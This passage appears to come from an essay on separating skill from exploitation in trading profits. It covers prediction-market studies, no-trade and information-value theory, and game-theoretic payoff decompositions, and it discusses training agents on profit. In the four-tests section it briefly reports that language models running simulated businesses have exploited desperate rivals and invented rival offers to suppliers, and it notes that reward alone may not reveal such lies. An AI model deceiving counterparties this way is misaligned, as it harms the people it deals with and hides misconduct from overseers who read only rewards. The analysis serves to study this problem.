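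Posting offers isn't reliably profitable either. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), by three members of the team, explains that the biggest winners and the biggest losers both act as market makers. A maker can lose money when its offers are mispriced or go stale.

Pew Research Center (2026) looked at 11,989 Polymarket accounts over six weeks in May and June 2026 and found that 56% lost money and 44% made money. Most accounts won or lost less than $100. The large totals come from a small number of accounts with much bigger gains or losses.

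Some winners may have known the outcome in advance. Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* describes a study by Mitts and Moran Ofir that flagged more than 210,000 suspicious bets on Polymarket. Nearly 70% of them won, for a total profit of about $143 million. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' performance. But if Mitts and Ofir are roughly right, the directional part of profit includes a lot of money made from inside information rather than judgement.

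### Makers, takers and optimists on Kalshi

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, analysed 46,282 Kalshi contracts up to April 2025 and found that makers earned higher returns than takers. They also found a favourite–longshot bias, meaning that contracts on unlikely events cost too much and contracts on likely events slightly too little. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. The bias affected both groups but was stronger for takers.

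The average return on a contract was about −20%, even though one side's loss is the other's gain, because the average gives equal weight to percentage returns on stakes of different sizes. When a 5-cent contract fails, its buyer loses 100% of the stake, while the buyer of the 95-cent contract on the other side gains only about 5%. The average of these two returns is negative, although the sums of money cancel. Measuring profits in cents per contract avoids this problem.

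As on a stock exchange, takers who accept a worse price may not be making a mistake. On 7 May 2025, someone who expected monthly inflation above 0.3% could buy YES on Kalshi immediately for 32 cents, or bid 30 cents and hope that somebody accepted. In Bürgi and colleagues' model, takers have more extreme beliefs and would rather pay the higher price than risk missing the trade, which is the right choice if their beliefs are correct. To match the data, though, the model must also assume that traders make the error of somewhat overestimating small probabilities.

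Posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it can also be costly. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, cites a study of the Helsinki stock exchange in which takers did better than makers around company earnings announcements, when news made posted offers out of date.

Bartlett and O'Hara provide the best evidence that makers profit from a specific error. They compared two groups of Kalshi markets. Single-name markets concern one person or company, such as whether a celebrity will attend the Super Bowl, so a few insiders may know the answer. Broad-based markets cover topics such as inflation or share indices, whose outcomes hardly anyone can know in advance. Glosten and Milgrom's model implies that makers should struggle where insiders are common. Orders moved prices more in single-name markets, which suggests more informed trading. But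 makers earned 1.91 cents per contract there, compared with 0.82 cents in broad-based markets.

The spread is too small to explain this. A maker who sells YES at 50 cents to someone who knows the event will happen loses 50 cents. If one taker in five is informed in this way, the maker needs an effective half-spread of 10 cents to break even, and the actual figure averaged about 3 cents. Bartlett and O'Hara therefore add a term to the maker's accounts. A maker at least breaks even if

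$$s + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma \;\geq\; \alpha\,\ell$$

where s is the income from the spread per contract, α is the share of trading that is informed, ℓ is the loss on an informed contract, and σ is the amount by which uninformed takers overpay.

They found that bettors overpaid for YES contracts in single-name markets, where the average price was 4.5 percentage points higher than the rate at which the events happened. Contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. In broad-based markets, the gap was 0.2 points. People who bet on a named person or company seem too ready to believe that something will happen, and their losses cover what market makers lose to insiders.

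Bartlett and O'Hara also divided the makers' profit in single-name markets according to what the taker bought and what happened:

| | Takers bought YES | Takers bought NO |
|---|---|---|
| Event did not happen | makers gained $18.22 million | makers lost $11.97 million |
| Event happened | makers lost $8.31 million | makers gained $6.65 million |

These figures add up to a profit of about $4.6 million. Bartlett and O'Hara describe the gains as a tax on uninformed takers and the losses as the cost of trading with takers who were on the right side. The table can't really support that description, because it sorts takers by whether their bets won. If everyone bet carefully at fair prices, about half of those who bought at 50 cents would still lose, and the table would make them look uninformed. The gap between prices and outcomes is much better evidence of error, since fair prices would not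 produce it.

Two of their cases show that makers can end up ahead or behind when some takers are better informed. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, members of a university fraternity heard from a relative of Jeff Bezos about the family's plans, and bought NO contracts on whether Bezos would attend. Makers lost money to them but still finished $29,274 ahead, because takers bought 518,000 YES contracts at an average of 19 cents and all of those contracts paid nothing. The other market was on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. An executive said "Warner Brothers", and the YES price jumped. Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase, and over the next 40 minutes takers who had understood this bought 210,000 NO contracts. Makers lost $85,407 during the call.

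Competition has not removed the overpayment. Someone who only sold YES in single-name markets would have earned $9.91 million, more than twice what makers earned by trading both sides. But the results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the worst losses would all have come in markets where insiders bought YES and the event then happened. Makers who also buy YES from mistaken NO takers are partly protected in those cases. Part of their profit is therefore payment for bearing risk, even though the money comes from other people's optimism.

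Bürgi and colleagues saw some evidence that the mispricing was fading by April 2025. Bartlett and O'Hara found that from late 2024 to early 2026, takers' choices in single-name markets became steadily more misaligned with outcomes. Makers' profit stayed between one and three cents per contract throughout that period.

### Whether past profit persists

If profit came from a lasting ability, whether at forecasting or at finding people who make mistakes, profitable traders should tend to stay profitable. Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, tested this on Polymarket in October 2026. They checked whether profit in one week predicted profit in the next for 1,101 accounts that looked like "smart money", meaning traders whose records suggest they know what they are doing.

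Past profit only weakly predicted future profit once Jia and Sun left out accounts that had made exactly zero the week before. With those accounts included, the odds of a profitable week were 2.63 times as high after a profitable week as after one without a profit. But there were many such accounts, and an account that does nothing one week will often do nothing the next. When they were left out, the predictions were barely better than guessing the average, and the fullest model's ability to pick out profitable accounts fell from 0.681 to 0.577, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Akey and colleagues likewise found only modest persistence from month to month, and they warn that it may reflect who stays in the sample rather than skill.

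This makes a record of profit a poor guide to skill, but it doesn't show that the winners were merely lucky. A few weeks of profit is a noisy measure, and the ranking of cryptocurrency accounts by price impact that Zhai studied was much more stable. A record of profit can also mislead because bets on related events tend to win or lose together, so twenty successful bets on one election night are closer to one success than to twenty. In Jia and Sun's simulations, when a test treated such bets as independent, 12.5% to 39.4% of the traders it identified as skilled were not. Accounting for the correlation reduced that share to 0.6% or less.

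Jia and Sun also tried copying the smart-money accounts with real money. They made 20 purchases of about $1 each, 13 of them at a higher price than the original trader had paid, and lost $3.04 in total. In a simulation with 283 purchases they gained $44.18, but one trade gained $56.07, so the other trades lost money overall. The samples are too small to show much about skill, but they illustrate that a follower can copy someone's choice of side without getting the same price.

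### What execution combines

Della Vedova's split shows that traders can be right and still lose money. It does not separate competence from exploitation, because a trader can get a good price through either.

Suppose a YES contract sells for $0.50, rises to $0.85 and then pays $1. One trader bought at $0.50 by posting an offer and waiting a day for someone to accept it. A second studied the polls and bought before the news spread. A third bought from a business that had held the contract as insurance and no longer needed it, so both sides were glad of the trade. A fourth bought from someone who had misread the rules. All four paid 35 cents less than someone who bought at $0.85, and they all get the same credit for execution under the split. Knowing that most of the bots' advantage came from early entry does little to show how they earned it, since a trader can enter early because of better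 information or to trade with the first overoptimistic customers.

Which of these is most common depends on why people trade. Bartlett and O'Hara argue that nobody uses a prediction market to rebalance a portfolio, and that most uninformed traders mistake their opinions for knowledge. If so, a large share of makers' profits comes from error. But US regulators class these contracts as swaps partly because businesses can use them to insure against events. Some people also presumably bet a few dollars for fun and don't mind losing them. The records show what each trader lost, but not whether they would have traded differently with more care.

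The Netflix market is one of the few cases where we can tell who profited from whose errors. The rules were public, so anyone who bought YES after hearing "Warner Brothers" could have avoided the mistake. The takers who bought NO had read the rules closely and thought quickly, and they profited because others had not. If everyone had read the rules, the YES price would not have jumped, and the careful readers would have had little to gain.

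## Is profiting from a mistake itself a skill?

The takers who bought NO during the Netflix call had read Kalshi's rules more closely than the people they traded with. Profiting from that mistake seems to have taken some ability, since a lot of skill consists in noticing what others miss. A chess player needs to know the game to see that a queen is undefended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence.

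A trainer who refused to reward profiting from others' mistakes might discourage skill as well as exploitation. In a market where people trade only to speculate, the trainer might have nothing left to reward, because careful speculators would not trade with each other.

### Why careful speculators would not trade

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) prove in *Information, trade and common knowledge* that, under certain conditions, private information gives nobody a reason to trade (the no-trade theorem). For example, a grain trader with a private report on the state of the crop would then have no reason to buy or sell grain futures based on it, although doing so seems natural.

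The theorem assumes that traders dislike risk, agree about how to interpret evidence even if they started with different opinions, and have already made every trade that benefits both sides, such as insuring themselves against a bad harvest. Each then learns something in private. If someone proposes a trade, it must be common knowledge that everyone finds it acceptable, meaning that each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. Since the traders need no more insurance, their only reason to accept is the hope of a favourable bet, but the other side's willingness to take the bet is evidence that it is unfavourable.

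Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben, considering an even bet of $1. Ann's chance of winning depends on a hidden number from 1 to 5, and each of them knows something about that number:

| Hidden number | Chance of this number | Ann's chance of winning | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
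| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the number is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, and Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, which gives each of them a two-thirds chance of winning. If they think no further, both accept. A little more thought doesn't change this, because Ann can work out that Ben would be tempted whether the number was 3 or 4, so she learns nothing from his acceptance.

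Following the reasoning to the end does change it. If the number is 1, Ben knows that he will probably lose, and he refuses. So Ann should refuse when she knows that the number is 1 or 2, because Ben will accept only if it is 2, which gives her a 25% chance of winning. For the same reason, Ben should refuse when he knows that the number is 4 or 5. So when Ann knows that the number is 3 or 4 and Ben accepts, it must be 3. The odds are then even, and anyone who dislikes risk will decline.

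We can also use these numbers to see where a speculator's profit comes from. If Ann and Ben both go by first impressions, or both reason to the end, each breaks even on average. If only Ben reasons to the end, he gains an average of 10 cents each time someone proposes the bet, and Ann loses 10 cents. He earns this by thinking more carefully than she does. Treynor (1999), in *Zero Sum*, similarly argues that gains and losses on securities depend on how far a trader underestimates the effect that the counterparty's motive will eventually have on the price.

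Actual markets are busy, so some of the theorem's conditions must fail. Some people trade because they need cash or insurance. Others trade on noise, which Black argued in *Noise* (1986) makes trading in financial markets possible. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, and so leaves out how prices form. Milgrom and Stokey themselves ask why anyone would gather information if nobody can profit from it.

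### Who pays for accurate prices

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that prices can't be perfectly accurate if information costs money. In its model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one, and anyone can pay a fee to learn part of what determines the risky asset's return. Those who don't pay see only the price. The price reflects some of what informed traders know, because they buy when the return looks high. But random changes in the asset's supply also move the price, and uninformed traders can't tell the two causes apart.

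As more traders pay for information, the price reveals more of it and paying becomes less worthwhile. The market settles when paying and not paying are equally attractive. In the version that Grossman and Stiglitz solve fully, as long as some traders pay and others don't, this happens when

$$\frac{\text{Var}(u \mid \text{price})}{\text{Var}(u \mid \text{paid information})} = e^{2ac}$$

The variances measure how uncertain a trader still is about the return after seeing the price or the paid information, and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If *ac* is 0.05, for example, someone who sees only the price must face about 10.5% more variance than someone who paid. If the price revealed everything, the ratio would be 1 and nobody would pay the fee. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and a low enough fee would be worth paying again.

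This is a good reason to let people profit from wrong prices. Farmers and manufacturers use prices to decide what to produce, so they benefit from accurate prices even if they never speculate. But someone has to pay to find the errors. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random changes in supply let informed traders earn back what they pay, and larger changes attract just enough extra informed traders to leave the price as informative as before. In *Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare*, Dow and Gorton (1994) describe fund managers who trade for no good reason because their clients can't tell a deliberate decision to hold from idleness, and they find that such trading can leave everyone better off.

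However, the uninformed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model are not making a mistake. They draw every conclusion they can from the price and choose to save the fee, and on average they do as well as the informed traders once the fee is counted. Ann, by contrast, would do better if she thought harder. The model shows that finding information must pay, but not that every way of profiting from someone else's ignorance is useful, and Grossman and Stiglitz say they have not addressed the social benefits of information.

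### Profit without a social benefit

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) found that information can be very profitable to one person but worthless to society as a whole. He distinguished discovery, which reveals something that would otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which is learning early what everyone will soon know anyway, such as tomorrow's weather.

His main example is a community of identical people who each have 100 units of corn. Next year each will have either 200 units, say if the weather is good, or 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim to one unit if the weather is good costs 0.3 units today, and a claim to one unit if it is bad costs 0.5.

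Suppose one person secretly learns that the weather will be good. This person's claims to 80 units of bad-weather corn are worthless, but the neighbours don't know that and will pay 40 units for them. The person can use those 40 units to buy claims to another 133 units of good-weather corn, and will have 333 next year instead of 200. The community grows no more corn than before, so the gain is a transfer from the neighbours. If everyone had learned the news at once, prices would have changed, but everyone would have eaten the same amount as without the news. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for the forecast.

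The forecast could be useful if people had a choice of what to grow. Hirshleifer lets each person invest one unit now in a crop that yields 25 units only in good weather or in one that yields 24 only in bad. At the prices above, these returns are worth 7.5 and 12 units today. The person who knows that the weather will be good still invests for bad weather, because the neighbours will pay more for a claim to a crop that will never exist. People invest for good weather only if the forecast becomes public. Hirshleifer notes that informed traders have a reason to publish what they know, but only after they have made their trades.

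Milgrom and Stokey argue that no one could profit privately in this example if the neighbours reasoned carefully, because an attempt to trade on the news would reveal it. Their argument makes the profit look more like exploitation, since it depends on the neighbours not asking why someone wants to sell.

Courts have faced the same problem. At the end of the War of 1812, a merchant named Organ got early news of the peace treaty and bought tobacco before the blockade of New Orleans ended. The seller tried to back out, but the US Supreme Court held in 1817 that Organ had no duty to share the news. Whitney, in notes for an economics course, gives arguments for and against the ruling. In its favour, information is costly, and Organ's purchase helped move the market towards its new price. But the ruling also encourages people to spend money on being first, and the private benefit of information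 has no direct link to its social benefit.

Hirshleifer's other examples show mismatches in both directions. A horse race might cost $100 to run and produce knowledge about horses worth $5. It may still go ahead if several owners each expect to make $90 by betting on their own horse, although they can't all be right. The inventor of the cotton gin made something of great value but earned little from years of trying to enforce the patent. Hirshleifer points out that the inventor could have speculated in cotton land instead, but he finds no necessary relation between the profit from such speculation and the value of the invention.

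### When exploitation pays better than improvement

*Exploitative Innovation* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) models how firms choose between making a better product and finding a new way to profit from customers' mistakes. In the model, several firms sell the same product for an upfront price, which customers see, and an additional price, such as a late fee, which customers ignore unless a firm draws attention to it.

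If firms can cut the upfront price as far as they like, competition returns the hidden fees to customers. Suppose the product costs $100 to provide and firms can collect $50 in hidden fees. Competition will push the upfront price down to $50, and firms will make no profit. A firm can then earn about $10 per customer by making its product worth $10 more than its rivals' products. It can earn the same by finding a way to collect $10 more in hidden fees than its rivals can. If rivals can fully copy either improvement, the firm earns nothing from it.

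The result changes when firms can't cut the upfront price any further. A bank that paid people to open a credit card account, for example, would attract people who took the money and never used the card. Suppose four banks share the market equally and charge zero upfront, the lowest price they can set. A card costs $70 to provide, close to an estimate that Heidhues and colleagues cite for opening a US account. Customers value it at $75, and the banks collect $100 in fees that customers don't expect. Each bank makes $30 per customer on a quarter of the market, or $7.50 per customer in the whole market.

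A bank could try to win the whole market by telling customers about the fees. But customers would then refuse to pay more than $75 in total, so the bank would make at most $5 per customer. It does better by keeping quiet. The next table shows what happens if one bank has a new idea and the other three copy it:

| Idea that all four banks adopt | Each bank's profit per customer in the market | Each customer's gain |
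|---|---|---|
| None | $7.50 | −$25 |
| Collect $10 more in hidden fees | $10.00 | −$35 |
| Make the card worth $10 more | $0 | $15 |

The new fee is profitable even though every bank copies it, but the better card wipes out the banks' profit, so the bank that thought of the card would have paid to prevent it. Once customers value a card at $85, a bank can make up to $15 per customer by exposing the fees and taking the whole market, so hiding them is no longer the more profitable choice. The banks then compete openly, and the total price falls to $70.

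A bank may even want to teach its rivals to exploit customers. If the banks could collect only $85 in hidden fees, each would make $3.75 by keeping quiet about the fees and up to $5 by speaking up, so the arrangement would collapse. If one bank found a way to collect $100 and shared it with the others, keeping quiet would become worthwhile for all of them.

Heidhues and colleagues don't test the model on data. They argue that it fits the spread of easily copied fees in credit cards but not in hotels, but admit that other explanations are plausible. They also call it unrealistically extreme to assume that one firm can educate every customer at no cost. Still, the model shows that competition need not remove exploitation, and that profit can reward exploitation while punishing improvement. An agent trained on profit would face the same incentives. Heidhues and colleagues add that reliably telling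 the two kinds of innovation apart "seems extremely difficult".

### Four tests

Four questions make it easier to tell them apart:

- Better counterparty: would the agent still have earned the reward if the other side had acted well?
- Surplus: did the total gain to all parties grow?
- Consent: would the counterparty accept the same deal with full information and enough time?
- Cause: did the agent cause the error or make it worse?

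The table applies them to six cases. The desperate rival is a competing business that has run out of stock and must fill an order tonight. The lie is an invented offer from another supplier. Language models running simulated businesses have exploited such rivals and told such lies.

| Case | Better counterparty | Surplus | Consent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a chess blunder | No | No | No | No, unless it was a trap |
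| Bluffing at poker | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Correcting a wrong price | No | Not between the traders | No | No |
| Serving an impatient trader | Yes, if the hurry is real | Yes | Yes, if the hurry is real | No |
| Charging a desperate rival more | Partly | The sale adds to it, but the higher price doesn't | Perhaps not, given more time | No, unless the agent caused the shortage |
| Lying to a supplier | No | The lie adds nothing | No | Yes |

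Bluffing is marked "partly" because some of its profit would survive against a better player, but the part that comes from timid opponents would not. Good poker players bluff even against strong opponents, because those opponents would fold to the strong hands of someone who never bluffed. The desperate rival is also marked "partly" because it can't escape the high price by thinking harder tonight, although it might have done so by planning better last week.

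Correcting a wrong price and lying to a supplier get almost the same results on these tests. Both earn a transfer that would vanish if the other side knew better, and neither increases the surplus between the parties. Only the cause test clearly separates them, because the trader found an existing error and the liar created one. A training environment that checked everything except cause could therefore treat the two alike.

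Chess and poker do badly in the table, although few people object to either. The players agreed to rules under which each tries to profit from the other's errors, and in poker the rules allow deception. For games like these, it makes more sense to ask whether the players would accept the game as a whole than each move in it. This reasoning does not extend to a supplier who answers an enquiry, because the supplier has not agreed to rules that allow bluffing.

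The consent test also depends on what the counterparty would get otherwise. Suppose an item costs a supplier $6 and is worth $10 to the buyer, and they would normally agree on $8. The buyer invents a rival offer of $7, and the supplier matches it. A supplier who knew the truth would still prefer selling at $7 to not selling, but would hold out for $8. The lie therefore passes the test if the alternative is no deal. The $7 deal should instead be compared with the one an informed supplier would have made. The same comparison applies to seller B's price of 9.50, which still left hurried buyers slightly better off than not buying.

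The right comparison for the desperate rival is harder to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, he receives 99.9% of the surplus, yet most people would say that the seller is the exploiter, so the size of each party's share is not a reliable guide. John Locke compared the price with what others pay. He thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100, but not to charge a high market price for corn in a town close to famine. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a similar standard, the price in a hypothetical competitive market without undue pressure or unequal information. By either standard, the agent may charge its rival for a late delivery, but not whatever price the rival is desperate enough to pay.

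### Which test for which purpose

The better-counterparty test matters most for measuring ability. It detects Ben's skill even though he earns nothing when Ann is careful, because he would lose an average of 10 cents against her if he went by first impressions. His reasoning therefore adds 10 cents in either case, raising his average from zero to 10 cents when Ann is careless and from a 10-cent loss to zero when she is careful. A trainer can reward that skill without supplying any careless opponents, which answers much of the objection that speculation leaves nothing else to reward. An agent that had only learned one opponent's habits would lose its advantage against a careful opponent. Theorists can make this comparison exact in games with known rules and payoffs.

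Welfare depends on the surplus, including gains and losses to people outside the deal. Correcting a price creates no surplus for the two traders, but it may help a farmer decide what to plant. The cost of finding the error also has to be subtracted, as in the $100 horse race. A trainer who cares about the counterparty also needs the consent test, because the size of the surplus does not show how the parties divided it. When seller B charged a hurried buyer 13, the sale created a surplus of 4 but left the buyer 3 worse off than if they had not bought.

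Whether someone profited honestly from a mistake depends on whether they caused it, which is hardest to judge when they stayed silent. Organ said nothing about the peace treaty, but he had not caused the seller's ignorance. The banks that kept quiet about their fees had designed those fees around what customers would overlook, which is much closer to causing the error. Outright lies are easier to judge, but the reward doesn't reliably reveal them. If a supplier checks the invented offer and refuses to lower the price, the agent earns nothing from the lie, and a trainer will find it only by reading what the agent wrote.

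## Can the split be made exact in games?

In a two-player zero-sum game, we can split a player's reward exactly into the part they would keep against a faultless opponent and the part that comes from the opponent's errors. We can do this because the rules of the game list every option and its payoff. Market records are a poor basis for the better-counterparty test because they don't show what each trader could have done instead.

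### The payoff identity

A strategy specifies how a player will act in every situation. It can involve chance, as in "play rock half the time". Let u(x, y) be the agent's average payoff when it plays x and the opponent plays y. The opponent's average payoff is −u(x, y).

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind with finitely many options has a value, v. The agent has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that stops the agent from earning more. When both use such strategies, they are in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, but some games favour one position. In Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, the value for the player who moves first is −1/18 of a chip per hand (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026, *AlphaExploitem*), so a first player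 who loses that much on average may be playing perfectly.

A best response is the strategy that earns most against a given opponent. Let m(x) be the agent's payoff when the opponent plays a best response to x, which is the worst average result that x can have. The exploitability of x is v − m(x), or how far a best response can push the agent below the value of the game. The opponent's regret is u(x, y) − m(x), or how much more the opponent could have earned with a best response than it did earn. Then:

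$$\begin{aligned} u(x,y) &= m(x) + [\,u(x,y) - m(x)\,] \\ &= v - \underbrace{[\,v - m(x)\,]}_{\text{agent's exploitability}} + \underbrace{[\,u(x,y) - m(x)\,]}_{\text{opponent's regret}} \end{aligned}$$

These two lines are the whole proof. The rules of the game determine both v and m(x), so the researcher has nothing to choose, unlike in the spread identity for shares.

The value minus the agent's exploitability is what the agent would earn if the opponent made no mistakes. Neither exploitability nor regret can be negative, so the agent earns more than the value only if the opponent's regret is larger than the agent's exploitability.

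### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An agent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, so it earns 0.25 per round. The table compares this with playing all three at random, and with a mixture of the two strategies.

| Agent's strategy | Payoff | Value | Exploitability | Opponent's regret |
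|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As above in four rounds out of five, paper in the fifth | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |

In each row, the payoff equals the value minus exploitability plus the opponent's regret. Always playing paper earns the most, but it is maximally exploitable because an opponent who switched to scissors would win every round. Each extra 0.01 of reward adds 0.04 to the agent's exploitability. A trainer who looked only at the reward would see steady improvement from the top row to the bottom.

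The opponent's regret is a poor measure of how badly the opponent plays in general. The opponent has the same strategy in every row, yet its regret rises from 0 to 1.25, mostly because an agent that always plays paper gives it such a good opportunity to miss. To measure the opponent's own weakness, we can write the identity from the other side:

$$u(x,y) = v + \text{opponent's exploitability} - \text{agent's regret}$$

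The opponent's exploitability is 0.25 throughout. The agent that always plays paper wins the full 0.25 and has no regret, while the agent that plays at random wins nothing and has a regret of 0.25. So profiting from a mistake counts as an ability here, since it lowers the agent's regret. The first version of the identity shows what the agent risked to make that profit.

Low exploitability doesn't make a player strong in every sense. Davis (2015) points out that exploitability doesn't account for how likely an opponent is to find the best response, and that it can correlate poorly with results in one-on-one play. How exploitable a player becomes when it exploits an opponent also depends on the method. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) compares several ways of exploiting flawed opponents in random zero-sum games, and some left the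 exploiter much more exploitable than others did.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent can sometimes profit from mistakes without taking any risk. In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and receives a jack, a queen or a king. A player can bet one more chip, and the other must then match it or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. One of Murgoci and colleagues' test opponents, the "folder", never bets and always folds to a bet.

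In the equilibrium strategy that they use for the first player, the player opens by betting with every king and a third of jacks, but never with a queen. Against the folder, this earns 1 chip with a king, 0 on average with a queen and −1/3 with a jack, for an average of 2/9, or 4/18. Betting with every card would earn a full chip per hand:

| First player's strategy | Payoff against the folder | Value | Exploitability | Folder's regret |
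|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 4/18 | −1/18 | 0 | 5/18 |
| Always bet | 18/18 | −1/18 | 5/18 | 24/18 |

The equilibrium player earns 5/18 more than the value and has zero exploitability. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) calls this kind of mistake a gift. An opponent's strategy is a gift if it is not a best response to at least one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the only equilibrium strategy is to play all three actions equally often, and every reply to it earns the same.

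The two had previously conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. Their 2015 paper disproved this. The agent keeps an account, k, which starts at 0. Before each hand it works out a best response to the way the opponent seems to be playing. In the simplest version, it plays that response if its exploitability is no more than k, and otherwise plays an equilibrium strategy. It then adds to the account whatever it earned above the value, averaging out the luck of the cards:

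$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t,y_t) - v \;\geq\; k_t - \text{exploitability}(x_t) \;\geq\; 0$$

The first inequality follows from the payoff identity, since the opponent's regret can't be negative. The second is the agent's rule about what it may risk. The account therefore never falls below zero. Since it records the agent's total earnings above the value, the agent expects to earn an average of at least the value per hand over any number of hands, whatever the opponent does.

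Suppose the agent always moves first against the folder and can see the opponent's whole strategy after each hand. One hand of equilibrium play adds 5/18 to the account, just enough to cover one hand of always betting. If the opponent was only pretending to be weak and now calls with kings and queens, it wins back the 5/18 it gave away. The account returns to zero and the agent goes back to equilibrium play, so the opponent gains nothing from the trap.

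In a real game, the agent sees only what the opponent did with one card. The algorithm then assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible in every situation the agent didn't see, so it doesn't count gifts the agent may not have received. McCracken and Bowling's earlier scheme, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, also varied how much the agent could risk, but they proved it safe only in the limit of infinite play.

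This guarantee limits the agent's losses but doesn't ensure that it wins anything from a weak opponent. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that covers both. The paper's agent can lose at most a small fixed amount in total, however long the match. It begins with a strategy very close to equilibrium and gives a little weight to a learning algorithm. Each time the equilibrium strategy seems to have done much worse than some alternative, the agent doubles the algorithm's weight. Against an opponent who favours rock, its winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds, minus a shortfall from learning that grows roughly with the square root of that number.

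That result applies to rock-paper-scissors even though the game has no gifts, because the agent accepts a small loss. But the agent sees only the results of its own actions, so the proof requires an equilibrium strategy that uses every action fairly often. If the strategy omits some actions, the agent can use the same method on the rest, but may miss mistakes it could exploit only with the omitted actions. The guarantee of winnings also assumes that the opponent doesn't react to the agent.

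### Selling to a buyer that learns

Many opponents react to the agent's play. A common standard for a learning algorithm is "no regret", meaning that its average payoff eventually matches what the best single action would have earned if played in every round. In a zero-sum game, the agent's average payoff against such a learner can exceed the game's value by no more than the learner's average regret, which shrinks towards zero. This follows from applying the payoff identity to the whole match.

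The agent can still gain something while the learner is learning. *On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies a standard family of algorithms that gradually shift towards whatever would have earned most so far. An agent that knows the algorithm can earn more than the value of the game by playing a fixed strategy. Its total extra gain is proportional to the number of inferior actions the learner has to abandon, divided by the learner's step size. The agent can also keep the learner switching back and forth by alternating between strategies. With a typical choice of step size, these gains grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so a match 100 times as long yields about 10 times the gain, or a tenth as much per round.

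Buyers who learn in this way have much less protection, because trade isn't zero-sum. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a seller who offers one item per round. The buyer values the item at 0.25 in half of the rounds, 0.50 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and then charges 1. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value and does whatever has earned most in total so far:

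- When the item is worth 1, the buyer takes it throughout and never loses.
- When it is worth 0.50, buying gains 0.50 in each free round and loses 0.50 in each later one. The total stays positive until the end, so the buyer keeps buying.
- When it is worth 0.25, each later purchase loses 0.75, and the early gains run out after round 800.

The seller earns 200 between rounds 600 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 after that, when the buyer buys half the time. The total of 400 is a third more than the seller could earn at any fixed price. At a fixed price of 0.25, the buyer would gain 300 and the total surplus would be 600. Under the seller's scheme, the buyer gains 150, so the total surplus falls to 550 even though the seller earns more.

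By adding more bidding options and timing them carefully, the seller can take nearly all of the 600. Braverman and colleagues prove that one such scheme works whatever the buyer's values are. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) explains why the seller can't do much better. Revenue equals surplus minus the buyers' gain, and a no-regret buyer's gain can't fall far below zero because the buyer can always refuse to bid.

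The scheme depends on the buyer being "mean-based", meaning it almost never chooses an action whose total payoff so far is clearly lower than another's. Many popular learning algorithms have this property. Braverman and colleagues also construct a buyer that resists the scheme by comparing its results with what it would have earned by acting as if the item were worth less to it. When the item is worth 0.50, for example, the comparison would show that this buyer could earn more by stopping after round 800, as it does when the item is worth 0.25. No seller can earn noticeably more from this buyer than by charging the best fixed price. A mean-based buyer that never bids above its value is partly protected. In the same example, a seller can still earn 350 from it by lowering the minimum bid over time.

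*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends these results to other games. It compares the agent's payoff with its Stackelberg value, the most the agent could earn by announcing a strategy and letting the other player choose a best response. Under mild assumptions, an agent can earn close to this value per round against any no-regret learner. The agent can't earn significantly more if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner has no "swap regret". A learner has swap regret if it would have done better by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played that action.

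Against a mean-based learner with three actions, the agent sometimes can earn more. Here is their example, with the agent's payoff first in each cell:

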